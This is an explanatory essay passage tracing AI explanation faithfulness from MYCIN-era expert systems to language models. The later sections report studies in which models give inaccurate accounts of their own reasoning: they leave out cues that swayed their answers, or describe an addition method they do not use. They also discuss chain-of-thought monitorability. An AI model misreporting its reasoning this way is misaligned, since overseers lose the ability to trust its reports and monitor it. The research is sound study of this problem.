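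The explanations did not come entirely from the record, though. Programmers had built knowledge of the interpreter, the part of MYCIN that chose which rules to try, into the routines that answered questions. Those routines did not read the interpreter's code, so if someone had changed the interpreter without updating them, MYCIN could have described a procedure it no longer followed. A rule-based system gives faithful explanations only if its designers connect them to the computation and maintain that connection.

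### The reason behind a rule

William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, with a tutoring program called GUIDON. He expected that a program which could explain its conclusions would be suitable for teaching, and found that its explanations left out much of what students needed. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his article of 1983, gives this rule as an example:

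if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline

Tetracycline is an antibiotic that accumulates in growing bones and can permanently blacken a child's teeth. MYCIN's WHY command could show that a rule had led the program to reject the drug, but it could not give the reason for the rule, because MYCIN contained none of this information. A doctor needs to know the reason to judge when to make an exception, such as when an infection threatens a child's life and no other drug is available.

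Clancey sorted the justifications of MYCIN's rules into four kinds. Some rules identify a thing by its properties, some state a common-sense fact ("if the patient is male, then the patient is not pregnant"), and some follow from a medical definition. Saying which of these three kinds a rule belongs to is usually enough to justify it. Rules of the fourth kind, causal rules such as the one about tetracycline, need an account of the underlying process.

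The rules also didn't record why people had written them in a certain way. One rule applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. The age condition was there only to stop MYCIN from asking about alcoholism in children, but MYCIN treated it like any other condition. The order of questions was often accidental. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them, so the true reason it asked a question first might be that its rule had a lower number. A student who took that order as a lesson in diagnosis would have been misled.

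Clancey found that doctors often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were evidently not reporting steps they had consciously taken. There is also no single complete explanation to record. The account of tetracycline could go on to the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone, and each further step would raise another question. People usually stop when an explanation reaches something familiar, such as damage to a child's teeth.

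An explanation can be false and still be helpful. Medical students long learned that bacteria "eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but it remains a good memory aid. Someone who judged explanations only by whether students found them useful would have rated this one highly.

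Clancey wrote a program that related MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which bacteria enter the body, travel to a site, multiply and cause symptoms. For example, the program explained a rule about alcoholism by stating that alcoholics may inhale organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs and have weaker defences against infection. This explanation gave a medical reason for the rule, but MYCIN had not used that reason when it applied the rule. Clancey later called such justifications "post-hoc design rationales" in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993). They help people interpret and improve a rule but don't prove that it is correct.

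### Recording reasons while writing the program

Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, tried to enable a program to give reasons for its advice to doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The original program could translate its code into English. For instance, it could report that it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 if the calcium in a patient's blood was above a certain level, but not why calcium mattered. Swartout compared this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. Such reasons can be missing from a program because it can run without them, even though the programmer needs them to write it.

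The translated code also included details that only a programmer would care about. One explanation had several steps in which the program moved a condition from one list to another, which kept its records in order but had nothing to do with medicine. A faithful report of every step was therefore harder for a doctor to follow than a less complete one.

Another method was to have people write explanations in advance and attach them to parts of the program. Swartout noted that programmers can change the code and the text independently, so the two may not match.

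William Swartout's system XPLAIN used a program to write another program, which advised doctors on doses of the heart drug digitalis. The first program started from the goal "administer digitalis" and broke it down into increasingly specific goals until it reached simple operations such as multiplying two numbers. It used medical facts and general principles, including the principle that the dose should be lower if a patient has a condition that makes a drug's dangerous effects worse. This principle applied to high calcium because both high calcium and too much digitalis can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. XPLAIN saved the tree of goals, so when a doctor asked for a reason, it could find the principle and facts behind the current step.

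XPLAIN's justifications were the reasons the second program had used to write the code, so they were faithful in a way that Clancey's added explanations were not. But they did not extend to the medical facts, which XPLAIN used without justification. In 1981 it covered only three of the conditions that increase sensitivity to digitalis, and a person had to supply the facts about each.

A learned decision tree resembles MYCIN in this respect. A program can report the path a request took through the tree, but it can explain why the tree tests condition C first only if the learning algorithm saved its counts of how well each condition separated approvals from refusals. Symbolic form makes a readable trace possible, but whether a system can give the reasons behind its rules depends on what the people or programs that made it recorded.

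### Explanations that a language model writes

MYCIN looked up its explanations in a record. When someone asks a language model for its reasons, the model generates more text, the same way it generated the answer. Nothing in the network's design guarantees that this text matches the computation that produced the answer. A full trace of the arithmetic would be faithful, but people couldn't read it.

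A chain of thought differs in that the model writes it before the answer and can use it. Some calculations are too long for a transformer to do in a single pass, so a model that gets them right must be using its intermediate text for part of the calculation. The model may be able to answer easier questions without that text.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning produces its answer by altering the reasoning. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning of Claude models short, inserted mistakes and rephrased steps, then checked whether the answers changed. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises this and similar work, in which models could often reach the right answer despite the changes, so the written steps did not produce the answer in those cases.

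Another kind of test adds a cue to the question, such as a remark that suggests a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the cue probably influenced it, and researchers can check whether its reasoning mentions the cue. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) used multiple-choice general-knowledge questions to compare ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to solve problems step by step. When a cue changed the answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the corresponding non-reasoning model.

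Different training can therefore make the same network design give much better or much worse explanations. But R1 still failed to describe the cue's influence in about two out of five cases. MYCIN would have scored 100% on a comparable test, because its trace listed every condition of every rule it had used.

A single percentage cannot describe how faithful a model is in general. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logical puzzles with hints to R1. In its chain of thought, R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. *Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from "monitorability", since reasoning that appears faithful may still be hard to monitor if it leaves out an important factor.

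Planted cues are artificial, and a model might omit them for reasons that do not arise in normal use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful explanations without planting cues. One sign is a model that gives the same answer to contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. For example, it might answer "yes" both when asked whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine and when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Danube. At least one of the arguments then cannot be the real reason for the answer, and something unstated, such as a preference for "yes", probably played a part. Reasoning models did better on these tests but were still not entirely faithful.

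Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank objected in 2024 that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another and do not examine its inner workings. An inconsistency shows that an explanation is incomplete or wrong, but a model could pass every consistency test and still describe a method it doesn't use.

### Adding one way and describing another

Anthropic's 2025 study of the internal circuits of Claude 3.5 Haiku found a case of this kind. When the model calculates 36 + 59, one group of internal features estimates the approximate size of the sum. Another works out the last digit exactly, since numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the usual school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

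That explanation is correct about what the model computes, because the school method also gives 95, but it is wrong about how the model gets there. If both methods always gave the same results, testing more sums would not reveal the error. The researchers found it by tracing activity inside the network.

The mismatch probably arose because training rewarded the model separately for adding and for explaining addition. The model learned to add because this helped it predict text that contains sums, and it learned to explain addition from text in which people describe the school method. Nothing required the explanation to match the model's own calculation. A programmer could produce the same fault in a rule-based system by attaching a prewritten explanation of carrying digits to a program that looks up sums in a table.

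### Whether models know more about themselves than others do

A model might describe itself correctly without examining itself. Its training text may include accurate statements about language models, or it may infer from general knowledge what a system like it would do. To rule this out, researchers compare a model's reports about itself with what another model can infer from the same evidence.

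In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained a language model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second one did, which suggests that it used information missing from the records. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones. The model may have computed its answer internally and then reported a property of it, much as the approval program can run its rule on a hypothetical request. This would give it information about its answers but not about how it produces them.

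Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald found no such advantage in 2025. They asked 21 open-source models for judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and compared the replies with the probabilities that the models assign to sentences. If a model has special access to its own knowledge, its replies should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, but the replies did not. Unlike Song and colleagues, Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own behaviour, so the ability may need training to appear.

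### Planting a concept in a network

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, used a more direct test, in which the experimenter changes the model's internal state and so knows what a correct report would be. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a report to count as introspective:

| Condition | What it requires | A report that fails it |
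|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | the description is true | a model claims to know something it does not know |
| Grounding | a different internal state would have led to a different description | a model calls itself a transformer because training text taught it to |
| Internality | the information does not come from the model's own earlier output | a model notices from its last few sentences that it keeps returning to one topic |
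| Metacognitive representation | the model registers the state before it puts it into words | a model has begun "I am thinking about", and an artificial impulse makes it add "love" |

Lindsey obtains a pattern for a concept by recording the model's internal values as it reads a text about the concept and subtracting the values for a neutral text. If three of the values are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 for a text in capital letters and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for an ordinary one, the pattern is 0.8, 0 and 0.1. He then adds a multiple of this pattern to the internal values at some layer while the model does something else.

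In the main experiment, Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. When he injected the pattern for capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed a thought related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. Other models did so less often.

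The models could also copy out a sentence while reporting a concept that Lindsey had injected at its words, so they did not simply confuse the injection with the text. In another experiment, he inserted an unsuitable word, "bread", into the model's reply. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for "bread" at an earlier point, the model accepted the word as intended.

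The "bread" experiment is good evidence that these reports depend on the model's internal state. It also shows that a report can depend on that state and still be false, because the model had not chosen the word in either case. It had apparently checked whether the word fitted its earlier internal values, which Lindsey had altered.

Lindsey is cautious about the results. The models failed most of the time, and injecting patterns creates a situation that never occurs in training or normal use. Lindsey can check only whether a model detected the injected pattern and named the concept correctly. Opus 4.1 described the injected thought as "overly intense", which may have been embellishment suggested by the prompt. Lindsey did not demonstrate the fourth condition directly, and a narrow, specialised mechanism might explain the successes.

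Guesses can also inflate such an experiment's results. If a researcher injects a concept in half the trials, a model that always replies "yes" reports every injection but also raises a false alarm in every trial without one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study using the same kind of test, tells the model that half the trials are controls. It scores detection separately from identification, so a model that notices a thought but names an unrelated concept does not count as having identified it.

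### Training for accurate explanations

The errors in these experiments have more to do with what developers reward than with Kleene's theorem or the prediction paradox. The theorem does not help a language model describe its reasoning, and the paradox does not prevent it from doing so. Ordinary training on text favours explanations like the ones people write. If developers then use a reward model, a second network that scores answers, the system may learn to write explanations that score well, whether or not they are true. Chua and Evans found some evidence that reward models make explanations less faithful. Training can also hide an ability that a model already has. Lindsey found that some older Claude models tended to refuse to take part in his experiments, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better.

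Belinda Li and colleagues tried to reward accuracy directly in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). They used existing methods of analysing networks to find out, for example, which input words had influenced an answer or what an internal feature represented. They then trained models on tens of thousands of these findings, phrased as explanations. The trained models could answer new questions of the same kind. A model usually explained its own computations better than a different model did, even if that model was more capable.

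A model trained to explain itself gives better evidence of usable self-knowledge than an untrained model does. But the training can only be as good as the analysis that supplies the right answers. If that analysis misses part of a computation, as sampled circuits often do, the model learns to miss it too. Checking an explanation exactly can also take an infeasible amount of computation, even when the network wrote the explanation itself.

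The explanations must also leave out much of the detail. A model that represents each token by 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits per token at a single layer. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 15.6 bits, so an exact report on one token at one layer could take about 4,200 tokens. A rule-based program with as much working memory would need an equally long report. The model therefore has to be trained to summarize, and someone has to decide which details matter, as Clancey had to decide where an account of tetracycline should stop.

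For agents, developers can also return to MYCIN's method. The software around the model can record every file the agent opens and every command it runs, and a short program can then answer questions about these actions without consulting the model. Such a record would reliably show that an agent had deleted a file. Its only evidence of the reason would be any text the model wrote before the deletion, and the tests with cues suggest that this text may leave out what influenced the decision.
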